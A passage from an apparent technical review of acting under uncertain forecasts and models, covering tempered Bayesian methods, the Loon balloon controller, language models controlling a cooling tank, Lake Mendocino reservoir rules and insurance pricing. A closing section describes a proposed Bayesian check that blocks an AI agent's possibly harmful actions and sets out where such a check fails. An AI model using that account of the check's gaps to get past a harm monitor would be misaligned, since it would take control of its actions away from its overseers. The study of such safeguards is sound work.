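With w = 0.05, 100 days of data count as five. The odds are then about e² to 1 in favor of the unbiased model, a probability of 88%, and the fill is 118 kWh at an actual cost of 18. The choice of 0.05 was lucky, and the benefit is temporary because after 1,000 days the odds reach e²⁰ to 1 and the fill falls back to 112.8 kWh.

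Jewson reviews ways of choosing w from the data, such as picking the value that makes the posterior's intervals cover their target at the stated rate in repeated samples. A single w generally cannot do this for every parameter at once. To address the problem of returning certainty, *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) uses a divisor that depends on how well the model fits. If the model is adequate, the divisor stays roughly constant and the intervals shrink as usual. If the model is misspecified, the divisor grows in proportion to the number of observations, so the intervals level off at a fixed width.

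Tempering widens the posterior but leaves it centred on the same wrong model. To move the centre, an analyst can replace the likelihood with a loss that reflects the decision, a method Jewson also covers. If the operator scored each model by the cost of the fills it recommends, the two models would be almost tied at 25 a day, so both would keep substantial weight for much longer. The analyst still has to set the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the same model ahead but makes the posterior far more concentrated.

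Risk-averse Bayesian methods change how the agent uses its belief. The agent might maximise the average over the least favourable share of models instead of the average over all of them. In the bandit, an agent that counts only the worse half of the possible values of p never tries the unknown arm. The ten-trial plan becomes worthwhile only when the agent counts at least the worst 70%. A designer can adjust the share to move between averaging and the worst case, but this has an effect only while several models have appreciable weight. Once the operator of the cooling store is certain of the unbiased model, every share of the posterior contains only that model, and the fill is 112.8 kWh however risk-averse the operator is.

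### A margin around the models

The remaining option is to consider models outside the set of candidates. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for this from axioms about rational preference. They call the candidates, which have some scientific rationale, structured models. Every other probability distribution is an unstructured model, and these form what they call a "protective belt" around the candidates. Stated for costs, the rule scores a decision by the largest value of

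(expected cost under p) − λ × (divergence of p from the nearest candidate),

where p can be any distribution and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The decision-maker picks the decision with the lowest score. A distant p counts only if it would be very costly, because the rule subtracts more for it. A smaller λ expresses more fear of misspecification. With an infinite λ, only the candidates count, and the rule becomes ordinary worst-case planning over them.

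For a single candidate the score has a closed form, λ log E[exp(cost/λ)], which for large λ is approximately

average cost + (variance of cost)/(2λ).

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that a similar expansion links uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning to a soft form of robust planning. The variance in the formula comes from the randomness that the candidate model predicts, but engineers usually use disagreement among networks instead.

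The table shows the rule applied to the cooling store when the operator considers only the unbiased model and when the operator considers both models.

| λ | Fill, unbiased model only | Actual cost | Fill, both models | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no margin) | 112.8 | 25 | 124.9 | 19 |
| 90 | 114.6 | 22 | 127.1 | 20 |
| 45 | 116.8 | 19 | 129.8 | 22 |

The margin recovers much of the loss when the only candidate model errs in the more costly direction, but it adds cost when the candidates already lie on both sides of the truth. Worst-case planning over the two models gives a smaller fill than averaging them equally (124.9 against 128.5 kWh), because it balances the two expected costs, while the average gains more from avoiding shortages under the biased model. Worst-case planning is therefore not always more cautious in the direction a designer worries about.

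The rule separates two attitudes that a single uncertainty set combines. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes them as fear that every candidate model is wrong, which λ controls, and aversion to not knowing which candidate fits best. A designer can therefore be wary that all the candidates are wrong but neutral about which one fits best. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend their rule to allow a Bayesian treatment of the candidates, so the agent can average over them and still keep a margin around each.

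*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) builds a similar hybrid but replaces λ with a fixed radius ε, considering every distribution whose divergence from a model is at most ε. The true demand distribution has a divergence of 0.32 from the unbiased model, so a radius of at least 0.32 would protect the operator even after the posterior had concentrated on that model. In practice nobody knows this divergence in advance. Held-out errors give some guidance on its size, but only for situations in the record.

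The margin could also depend on evidence. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that worries less about misspecification when a model fits past observations well. In the long run, such an agent may behave as an ordinary Bayesian, a worst-case planner or a robust controller, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises its concern. It may also cycle between caution and confidence.

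### When to average and when to plan for the worst

Averaging over plausible models provably outperforms planning for the worst case in at least some problems. The NEUBAY paper constructs a bandit and a dataset with few trials of the better arm, in which the Bayesian policy outperforms the worst-case policy by a definite margin with some fixed probability. Both policies perform worse when they take actions that the data cover poorly, but the worst-case policy's loss depends on the plausible model for which the data are least adequate, while the Bayesian policy's loss depends on an average over models. The proof requires the posterior to include the true model, and it covers only a constructed example, so a designer cannot use it to decide which method suits a given plant.

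To gain this advantage, the agent also needs time to use what it learns. In the bandit, the ten-trial plan earns about 10 more than the known arm over 100 pulls, but an agent with a single pull gains nothing by experimenting. The agent must also see the results of its experiments, and an operator who never measures unmet demand doesn't see them.

Mistakes also have to be tolerable. If trying the unknown arm carried a 5% chance of breaking the machine, the ten-trial plan would no longer be worthwhile once a breakdown lost more than about 200 in reward, four times the known arm's total over the whole run. The damage from a robot falling downstairs could easily exceed that limit. The NEUBAY team therefore suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

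Averaging over models requires defensible probabilities. The record supplies them for ordinary days at the cooling store, and even ten errors justify only a small increase in the fill. For a heatwave hotter than any in the record, the answer would depend almost entirely on the prior. An operator who can name a credible upper limit for demand but has no basis for probabilities below it would do better to plan for the worst case within that range, at least until someone has measured the first such heatwave.

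## Giving the policy the forecast error as an input

A penalty or safety margin chosen during training usually stays fixed afterwards, but forecasts are more reliable on some days than on others. Engineers can instead give the policy the current uncertainty along with the forecast, and let it learn during training how to respond.

Suppose the operator of the cooling store receives an ensemble forecast whose daily spread matches its errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 6 kWh on 60% of days and 14 kWh on the rest, so the overall standard deviation is still 10 kWh. With the bias corrected, the best single fill for all days is 119.4 kWh, at an average daily cost of 18.4. If the operator also uses the spread, filling to 115.7 kWh on low-spread days and 125.9 kWh on the others lowers the average daily cost to 16.1.

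The best fill is still 1.28 standard deviations above the corrected forecast, but the standard deviation is now specific to each day. A learned policy has to find the factor of 1.28 from its rewards, so the designer doesn't need to work it out. This is an advantage in tasks too complicated for a formula.

The disadvantage is that the forecast becomes part of the state, which makes the learning problem larger. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, study an agent that can see where every sequence of actions would lead over the next few steps. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 10²⁰ possible forecasts for a single step. They prove that exact planning with two or more steps of lookahead is NP-hard at any fixed discount factor. Their approximate method solves the problem for a random sample of possible forecasts,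 then uses the solution to estimate the value of what happens beyond the agent's current forecast. On a benchmark for controlling storage at a wind farm, it did substantially better than an earlier method that commits to a block of actions at a time. The main results assume perfect forecasts, with an extension to noisy ones.

### The Loon balloon controller

Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, provided internet access from balloons about 20 km above the ground. A balloon could only rise, sink or hold its height, so it steered by moving to heights where the wind blew in a useful direction. Its controller was designed to keep it within 50 km of a chosen point without using too much battery power.

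The balloon could measure the wind only along its own path. It depended on forecasts for every other place and height, and these are not always accurate (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Loon and Google trained a neural network to steer under these conditions and published the details in *Nature* in December 2020.

According to Osprey's accompanying commentary, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, the team made the training winds by adding random noise to a historical record of global winds, to cover the range of winds that could plausibly occur. The same recorded wind could therefore lead to many different flights, and a policy that relied on the exact recorded value would often drift away from its target. The network was trained for tens of millions of simulated hours.

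A Gaussian process, which Kennedy and O'Hagan used to model a simulator's discrepancy, combined the forecast with the balloon's own measurements. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in a later simulator. It estimates the forecast's error at other heights from the differences between forecast and measured winds along the balloon's path.

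For example, suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 m/s at every height, and the wind at the balloon is 3 m/s stronger than forecast. If errors just above the balloon have a 0.9 correlation with the error at the balloon, the corrected wind there is 2.7 m/s stronger than forecast, and its standard deviation falls to 1.7 m/s. At a distant height, where the correlation is only 0.2, the correction is 0.6 m/s and the standard deviation is still 3.9 m/s. Two heights may therefore have equally favourable winds on average but very different chances of carrying the balloon the wrong way.

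According to Osprey, the network's inputs included the resulting winds, their statistical uncertainty, and a few facts about the balloon. The network could learn when an uncertain wind was worth trying without a hand-written rule, because moving to a height with an uncertain wind sometimes reduced the balloon's time near the target during training.

The team compared the learned controller with StationSeeker, Loon's earlier controller, which engineers had refined over many years. Candido reports a dramatic improvement on Loon's simulation benchmark. AI Business, citing the *Nature* paper, says the learned controller stayed within 50 km of the target 55.1% of the time on average, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of about 3.5 hours a day. In a July 2019 test over Peru, a balloon controlled by an early version stayed closer to the target throughout than a nearby balloon controlled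 by StationSeeker.

A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned controller. Loon chose a place on the equator where StationSeeker was already known to perform very well. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to move quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the learned controller let its balloons drift anywhere inside the 50 km circle. Loon then adopted the learned controller for normal operations.

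Osprey cautions that unusual winds from higher latitudes probably helped the balloons during the campaign, and that the system might perform poorly elsewhere. The flights also can't show how much the uncertainty input contributed, because the new controller differed from StationSeeker in many ways. For example, it was trained on noisy winds, which could have made it cautious even without that input. Separating the two effects would require a second network trained the same way but without the uncertainty input.

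### A planner that ignores the uncertainty

Pasetsky and colleagues later compared Loon's controller with model predictive control, in which a planner optimises a sequence of actions over the next few hours, carries out the first part and plans again. They used the open simulator from *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022), which generates forecasts with a neural network trained on past weather, then adds smoothly varying noise to produce the "true" winds.

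The planner looked 12 hours ahead and replanned every 72 minutes. It used the Gaussian process's corrected winds but treated them as certain. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, it kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Loon's controller, a gain of about 1.8 hours a day. It also triggered the low-battery safeguard less often. At ordinary noise levels, then, better planning outweighed any benefit Loon's network got from its uncertainty input.

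Correcting the forecast mattered a great deal. The planner did better with a corrected column of winds, assumed constant across space and over the 12 hours, than with an uncorrected forecast that varied over space and time. Extending the plan from 12 to 24 hours made the results worse.

The team then scaled the noise up and flew 100 simulated flights at each level. The planner's lead shrank as the noise grew and disappeared at about three times the usual level. Pasetsky and colleagues attribute the decline to the planner ignoring uncertainty, and suggest using the Gaussian process's uncertainty in future versions. They attribute the learned controller's resilience to its cap on the wind speeds fed to the network, which keeps extreme winds from producing wholly unfamiliar inputs. The crossover is therefore consistent with the uncertainty input helping, but it isn't strong evidence that it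 does.

Simple noise may also imitate real forecast errors poorly, and a policy trained on it would then learn to handle the wrong kind of error. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on balloons at the US Naval Research Laboratory, instead uses one set of winds as the forecast and a different set as the truth. It leaves uncertainty inputs to future work. Information about uncertainty can also help before a flight. *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons* (2025), a thesis, found that ensemble wind forecasts improved the choice of launch position 24 to 72 hours ahead.

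### Cooling storage with a forecast that is too low

A language model can receive information about uncertainty as text. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) tested whether such models would use it. The test used a simulated Tokyo office with a 300 kWh cooling tank and a 100 kW heat pump. Each working hour, a controller set the pump to zero, one-third, two-thirds or full output. The aim was to minimise carbon emissions over three days, with a large penalty for unmet demand.

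With perfect forecasts, the lowest possible emissions were 60.8 kg. Predictive control and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, each reached 60.9 kg. The smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-20b started at 70.5 kg and improved to 61.2 kg after fine-tuning on 30 example decisions. An exact planner that knew future demand had scored every possible action in those examples. Keeping cooling in reserve for forecast errors had no value in those scores because the forecast was never wrong.

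The researchers then made the demand forecasts 5.1% to 11.9% too low. Predictive control ran short of cooling, which no other controller did in any of the experiments. The heat pump could easily have met the office's demand, which peaked at about 48 kW, so the schedule caused the shortfall. For example, a planner that expects demand of 40 kWh in the next hour might run the pump at one-third output and take the remaining 7 kWh from the tank. If that empties the tank and demand is actually 45 kWh, the office is 5 kWh short.

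The language models received a warning that the forecasts might be wrong, along with running error statistics. GPT-5 kept a buffer without becoming uniformly cautious. At 9:00 on the third day, with the tank nearly empty, it chose two-thirds output. This was enough to cover demand above the forecast and store a little cooling in the tank, while leaving most of the charging for later hours with cleaner electricity. It cited the forecast's roughly 12% shortfall among its reasons.

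The fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b received the same information, but its written reasoning treated the forecast as exact. It didn't run short either, though Shioda and colleagues decline to call this robust, because its reasoning didn't account for the errors and it might have run short under a different pattern of errors.

The comparison with predictive control was uneven because the planner received the low forecasts with no warning and no error statistics. Every forecast was too low, by an average of 8.5%, and raising them all to correct for that average would have brought each within 4% of real demand. A planner with that correction might have avoided the shortage.

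The warning also told the models to make decisions "leaving buffer for possible underestimation", so GPT-5 may have been following an instruction as much as drawing a conclusion from the statistics. The test covered only one three-day scenario. The researchers don't report how gpt-oss-20b responded to the warning before fine-tuning, so the training may have taught the model to ignore uncertainty, or the model may never have been able to use it. They suggest that larger models may be better at revising an assumption when the prompt contradicts it, but they base this on an analogy with other research.

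### Training at different levels of forecast error

A policy can also learn caution without receiving any measure of uncertainty, if it trains on forecasts that are wrong by about as much as they will be in use. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) simulated a local power network cut off from the main grid and trained a separate agent for each of six levels of error in the wind and solar power forecasts. Each agent had six hours to restore electricity to 15 loads, using a battery, a fuel-powered turbine, solar panels and a wind turbine. The reward was higher for restoring important loads and lower if the agent later had to cut them off again.

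The table compares predictive control with agents that could see one, two or six hours of forecasts. Higher rewards are better.

| Forecast error | Predictive control | Learned, 1 hour | Learned, 2 hours | Learned, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.98 | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.94 |
| 5% | 18.63 | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.56 |
| 10% | 17.28 | 16.63 | 18.29 | 15.81 |
| 15% | 15.10 | 18.63 | 17.58 | 15.79 |
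| 20% | 14.57 | 18.48 | 17.96 | 15.19 |
| 25% | 12.86 | 16.70 | 16.64 | 14.07 |

Predictive control was best with perfect forecasts but lost 36% of its reward as the forecast error rose to 25%. The agent with two hours of forecasts lost 12%, and the one with six hours lost 26%. Looking further ahead helped little when the later part of the forecast was unreliable.

The one-hour column falls to 16.63 at 10% error and rises to 18.63 at 15%. Larger errors shouldn't help, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs, and small gaps in the table mean little. The comparison with predictive control is also hard to interpret. The paper says its predictive controller assumes accurate forecasts, but cites a method that it elsewhere says holds power in reserve against forecast errors.

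Training on wrong forecasts was not enough by itself. Two other learning algorithms, trained at the same error levels with two hours of forecasts, did much worse. One had a negative reward at every level, and the other had a reward between about 6 and 11.

The paper's main method also learns from experience across many outages, and a penalty for cutting off restored loads encourages it to hold power back. In one scenario, predictive control restored many loads early, while the wind was strong, and later had to cut some of them off. The learned controller began with four high-priority loads and used surplus wind power to charge the battery. Over 15 scenarios, it restored 96% of the load on average, against 82% for predictive control.

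Each agent in the table trained with only one level of forecast error. An input stating that level would have been constant, so the agent could not have learned from it how to respond to a different level. An operator whose forecast errors vary from 5% on calm days to 25% on stormy ones would need to switch between agents, or train one agent on all the levels and give it the current level as an input.

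### When a policy learns to use the input

These results suggest that an agent uses stated uncertainty only if its training rewards doing so, or if it already had the ability before training. Engineers could test this rule. For the cooling store, the effect of training can be calculated exactly. The table shows the fills that a perfectly trained policy would learn, and what they would cost in use. In every row, the policy receives the bias-corrected forecast of 108 kWh and a stated standard deviation for the day.

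| Training and use | Fill on steadier days (kWh) | Fill on other days (kWh) | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with demand always equal to the forecast | 108 | 108 | 37 |
| Trained with real errors, but stated deviations shuffled between days | 119.4 | 119.4 | 18.4 |
| Trained with real errors and correct stated deviations | 115.7 | 125.9 | 16.1 |
| Same training, but stated deviations half the true size in use | 111.8 | 117.0 | 20.4 |

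In the first row, the policy receives the right information every day, but training doesn't teach it to use that information because the best fill never depended on it. This resembles the fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b. In the second row, errors occur but the stated deviation doesn't indicate their size, so the policy learns one margin for all days. The input improves the decision only in the third row.

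A large language model may already have some of this ability because it has learned from text what a warning about a forecast usually implies. GPT-5's response is consistent with this, but its prompt also told it to keep a buffer. A clean test would give a model only the error statistics, vary their size while keeping the forecast fixed, and measure how its actions change. For the cooling store, a well-trained policy would raise the fill by 1.28 kWh for each additional kWh in the stated deviation. Running the test on gpt-oss-20b before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training removed this ability.

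Shioda and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the exact planner scores each action against many versions of future demand instead of one known future. A sensible buffer would then earn more than an empty tank. The size of the forecast errors would need to vary between examples, and the prompt would need to state that size correctly. Otherwise the model might learn a fixed buffer, as in the second row.

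*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy a posterior over the system's hidden parameters, as in the Bayes-adaptive problem, rather than only a standard deviation. The method also limits the average loss over the worst outcomes. In a test on share trading, it raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.54 to 1.74 and roughly halved the largest fall in value. Because the method also changes the forecasts, the planning and the treatment of risk, this result doesn't show how much the posterior contributed.

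The last row of the table shows the main danger of relying on such an input. If the stated deviation is too small, the policy shrinks its margin and does worse than one with a fixed margin. The stated deviation can be wrong by a constant factor, as long as that factor is the same in training and in use. If it had been half the true size throughout training, the policy would have learned to multiply it by 2.56 instead of 1.28, and the cost would still be 16.1. But if the forecasters then corrected the spread without telling the operator, the policy would add twice the margin it needed, and the cost would rise to 23.7. Correcting the forecast's spread can therefore make decisions worse until someone retrains the policy or converts the new spread back to the old scale.

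## Choosing when to act conservatively

A policy can learn how much safety margin to keep only if it practises on many decisions of the same kind. For rare events such as floods and hard frosts, a person usually has to specify how likely a harm must be before the agent gives up some reward to avoid it.

### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for decisions with two options. Protection costs C and prevents a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, an unprotected user expects to lose pL, so protection is worthwhile when

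p > C/L.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, which a user should buy whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10%. The same rule applies to each extra kWh in the cooling store, where the cost-loss ratio is also 1/10, so the best fill leaves a 10% chance of a shortage.

An overconfident forecast can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard for 1,000 or risk losing a crop worth 10,000. The forecast low is 2 °C, and damage begins at 0 °C. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the chance of damage is 16%. The grower should protect the orchard, because leaving the crop exposed would cost about 1,590 on average. With an ensemble that has half the correct spread, the estimated chance is only 2.3%, so the grower does nothing. The grower would make the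 same mistake whenever the forecast low is between 1.3 and 2.6 °C.

A forecast with too little spread gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Users then protect too seldom if protection is cheap, and too often if it costs more than half the loss it would prevent. For this reason, *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) recalibrates its frost probabilities on held-out data before calculating their value to users.

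A single forecast is the extreme case of overconfidence because it gives every event a probability of either 0 or 1. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with an ensemble in predicting unusually warm weather one day ahead. The single forecast led to better decisions than long-run frequencies only for users whose ratio of protection cost to potential loss (C/L) was between 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble did so from 0.01 to 0.71, so it also helped users whose protection was very cheap relative to their potential loss.

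A good overall score doesn't guarantee good decisions for a particular user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's ensemble with a learned one, ArchesWeatherGen, on simulated decisions about frost protection. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar CRPS for temperature, but choosing the learned model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones. The cost functions were plausible but invented, so the change in ranking between crops matters more than the percentages.

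The rule also treats each decision as separate. If a grower acts when the chance is just above 10%, about nine in ten of those alarms will be false, and the grower may stop responding to them. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* therefore adds penalties for lost trust and for losses that compound.

### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, needs empty space for winter floods and stored water for the dry summer. For decades the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, limited storage by season. In midwinter it released any water above 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 m³), whatever the forecast. In summer the limit rose to 111,000 acre-feet, a few feet below the emergency spillway. If the rain stopped early, the reservoir started the summer short of water.

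Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, describe an alternative from the local water agency, Sonoma Water. It uses an ensemble of 61 forecasts of the flow into the lake over the next 15 days. For each new ensemble, a computer model:

1. adds each forecast inflow to the current storage, assuming no flood release;
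2. counts the share of ensemble members that exceed 111,000 acre-feet at each time ahead;
3. compares this share with the largest share allowed at that lead time;
4. finds the release that brings the share down to the allowed level, within limits on river flow and how fast it may change.

For example, if the allowed share ten days ahead were 20%, up to 12 of the 61 members could exceed the limit. The operators would need to release enough water by then to bring the member with the 13th-highest storage down to 111,000 acre-feet.

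The allowed shares form a risk tolerance curve. *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from CW3E, a research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, reports a test of 1,773 candidate curves. The two best allowed no member to exceed the limit in the first four days. They differed after that but scored equally well, so the test did not show how much risk to accept at longer lead times.

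It makes sense for the tolerance to rise with lead time. Operators will see many new forecasts before a storm ten days away arrives, and rainfall forecasts more than eight days ahead often gave false alarms. A storm two days away leaves little time to release water. At 4,000 cubic feet per second, the maximum release rate at normal winter storage levels, releasing 11,650 acre-feet takes about a day and a half, and longer if the river downstream is already high.

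In *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues chose their curve by simulating the years 1985 to 2010 and scoring each candidate on stored water and reduced flooding, with a score of zero if any water went over the spillway. In five trials, they fitted the curve to 16 years and tested it on the other ten. Three trials produced the same curve. In another, the fitting years left out the large flood of February 1986, and the resulting curve caused a spill when tested on it. They conclude that their final curve is probably overfitted.

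They also found that the inflow forecasts tended to be too low from December to March, especially in the first six days. They tuned the curve on those forecasts, so it probably compensates for some of the bias. Anyone who corrects the forecasts should therefore tune the curve again.

Jasperse and colleagues compared four forecast-based rules with the old one in simulations of 1985 to 2017 and of larger, artificial floods.

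| Rule | Median storage on 10 May | Spill in a 1-in-500-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble rule, no seasonal limit | +27% | −28% |
| Ensemble rule, capped at 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter | +15% | −55% |
| Same cap, with refilling from 15 February | +20% | −56% |
| Five-day single forecast, three storage limits | +18% | −30% |

The programme's steering committee preferred the third rule. Expected flood damage under all four rules stayed within about 2% of the old figure. The single-forecast rule stored about as much water as the capped ensemble rules but reduced extreme spills less. The team had no full archive of single forecasts and built substitutes from the ensemble, partly by taking its 75th percentile, so this rule wasn't a pure test of ignoring uncertainty.

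The researchers needed artificial floods because the 1985–2010 record contained only one major flood, of a size expected about once in 25 years. They multiplied the rainfall in past storms to create floods expected once in 200 or 500 years. They also multiplied the forecast rainfall by the same factor, which assumes that forecasters would predict an unprecedented storm about as well as they predicted the original.

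The Corps tried the capped rule in practice in the 2019 and 2020 water years, which run from October to September. The winter of 2019 was wet. In late February, forecasters failed to predict that a storm would stall over the river basin, so the operators had less warning than usual, but they still managed the reservoir safely. By mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rule, but later releases removed the whole gain by early April.

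The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the rule left 19% more water in the lake, an increase of over 11,000 acre-feet. About 5,000 acre-feet of that came through a tunnel from another river during a rainless February. According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

In October 2025 the Corps made forecast-based operation permanent. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) says the new manual lets the Corps keep up to 11,650 extra acre-feet when forecasts indicate this is safe. Sonoma Water reports a 20% storage gain in the first year. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* puts the total gain from 2017 to March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet. The ensemble tool only informs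 recommendations, and the Corps' managers decide the releases.

A designer has to specify which harm an action should avoid before calling it conservative. Releasing a lot of water from a reservoir reduces the risk of flooding but increases the risk of shortage in a drought, because the water can't be recovered.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

Economists' usual argument for doing less under uncertainty comes from William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). A policymaker wants to close a gap g, and an action of size u closes bu of it. The effect b is uncertain, with mean m and variance σ². The expected squared error is

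(g − mu)² + σ²u².

The second term grows with the action, so a larger action makes the outcome less certain. The error is smallest at

u = mg/(m² + σ²).

If each unit of action has a mean effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the action u that minimizes expected squared error is 0.8g, where g is the desired change. This is 80% of the best action if the effect were certain. An operator who wants to cool a hall by 5 °C should therefore aim for 4 °C. The expected squared error is then 5, compared with 6.25 for the full action and 25 for doing nothing.

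Brainard's discount applies to uncertainty about what the action does. If the operator knows the effect of the cooling but is unsure of the gap, the best action under squared error is to close the average gap in full. The answer also changes if errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, as in the cooling store. Brainard also showed that the best action depends on how the two uncertainties are correlated. If cooling tends to work best when the gap is largest, the best action can be larger than it would be under certainty.

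Ulf Söderström found another exception in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002). A central bank that is unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more strongly than it would if it knew. This is because unknown persistence creates less uncertainty about future inflation when current inflation is closer to its target.

Uncertainty can justify a larger immediate correction. Suppose a hall is 4 °C too warm. Removing u degrees immediately incurs a penalty of 5u², and each of the next five hours adds a penalty equal to the square of the remaining excess. If that excess stays constant, the operator minimizes the total penalty by removing half of the original excess, or 2 °C. If the remaining excess is instead multiplied between hours by an independent random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, its expected square grows by 25% an hour, and the best correction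 rises to 62%, or about 2.5 °C.

Reducing every action by a fixed proportion is a poor way to express caution, because although uncertainty about an action's effects favours a smaller action, uncertainty about how a problem will develop if left alone can favour a larger one.

### Higher stakes, more models

These calculations all start from a single set of probabilities, but competing models often give different ones. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) describes this problem for hurricane insurers. One leading modelling firm uses 13 models, and a Florida commission's assessment used 972. The standard historical database contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Bradley notes that theories of how to choose when models conflict rarely explain how many models to take seriously.

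*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) builds on a theory by Brian Hill and uses the stakes of a decision to determine how many models to consider. An insurer starts with the model it trusts most and adds others in order of trust, producing wider and wider ranges for the probability of a hurricane. The insurer can be more confident in a wider range because it excludes fewer possibilities. It groups the ranges into low, medium and high confidence, then rates the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1. A "cautiousness" function, which the insurer sets in advance for all its decisions, gives the confidence level that those stakes require. The insurer then plans for the worst probability in the narrowest range at that level.

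In the paper's example, a contract pays 100,000 dollars if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale within the year. The insurer holds that amount as capital, which costs 5,000 dollars a year. The lowest acceptable premium is this cost plus the expected payout.

| Models used | Probability | Lowest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence: best model only | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average of all ten | 0.72% | $5,720 |
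| Medium confidence: best five | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence: best nine | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75, which requires medium confidence. The resulting premium is 40 dollars higher than the one based on the average and 680 dollars lower than the one based on doubling, a rough adjustment that insurers described to the researchers. If 20 contracts shared the cost of capital, the premium would be 1,010 dollars at medium confidence, 970 using the average and 1,690 using doubling, so doubling would make the insurance far more expensive.

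Roussos and colleagues consider the doubled price unjustified caution. But their example assumes that the ten models represent all the major scientific views, and real sets of models may be less varied. Twelve of the modelling firm's 13 models are combinations of just three modelling choices, so they may share errors, and the widest range could still exclude the true value.

The method also relies on judgement. In the example, the insurer moves a boundary between confidence levels so that no price depends on a model built for another region. The method is still more consistent than an improvised safety factor, because a manager cannot quietly become more cautious about one contract than about another with the same stakes. It could also let a building operator plan with a few trusted models for an office and a much wider set for a hospital.

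### Blocking an action that may cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before an AI agent takes it. The check uses many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability and a prediction of how likely the action is to cause a specified harm. It blocks the action if any theory that is still plausible puts the probability of harm above a set limit.

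Bengio and colleagues' check is stricter than averaging the chance of harm across theories. Suppose the limit is 1%, and one theory has a posterior of 97% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of harm. Another has a posterior of 3% and gives it a 20% chance. The average, weighted by posterior, is about 0.7%, so a check on the average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues' check would block the action if it counted the second theory as plausible.

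The guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, a true theory is unlikely ever to lose nearly all its probability. If its probability starts at 1%, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever fall below 0.05%, a twentieth of its starting value. A check that includes every theory above 0.05% therefore has at least a 95% chance of always including the true one. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm among those theories is at least as high as the true probability. With such a low threshold, however, a single false theory that predicts harm can block a useful action.

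The argument assumes that a true theory is among the candidates. The cooling store operator with two wrong models became almost certain of the unbiased one, so the check would use only that model. The model gives a 2.3% chance of a shortage with a fill of 120 kWh, so a check with a 5% limit would allow the fill, even though the real chance is 12%. Worst-case training has the same weakness when its uncertainty set doesn't include the real system.

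A check of this kind also needs an alternative to the blocked action. If some plausible theory predicts harm from every option, including doing nothing, the check gives the agent no guidance.

### Conditions for caution

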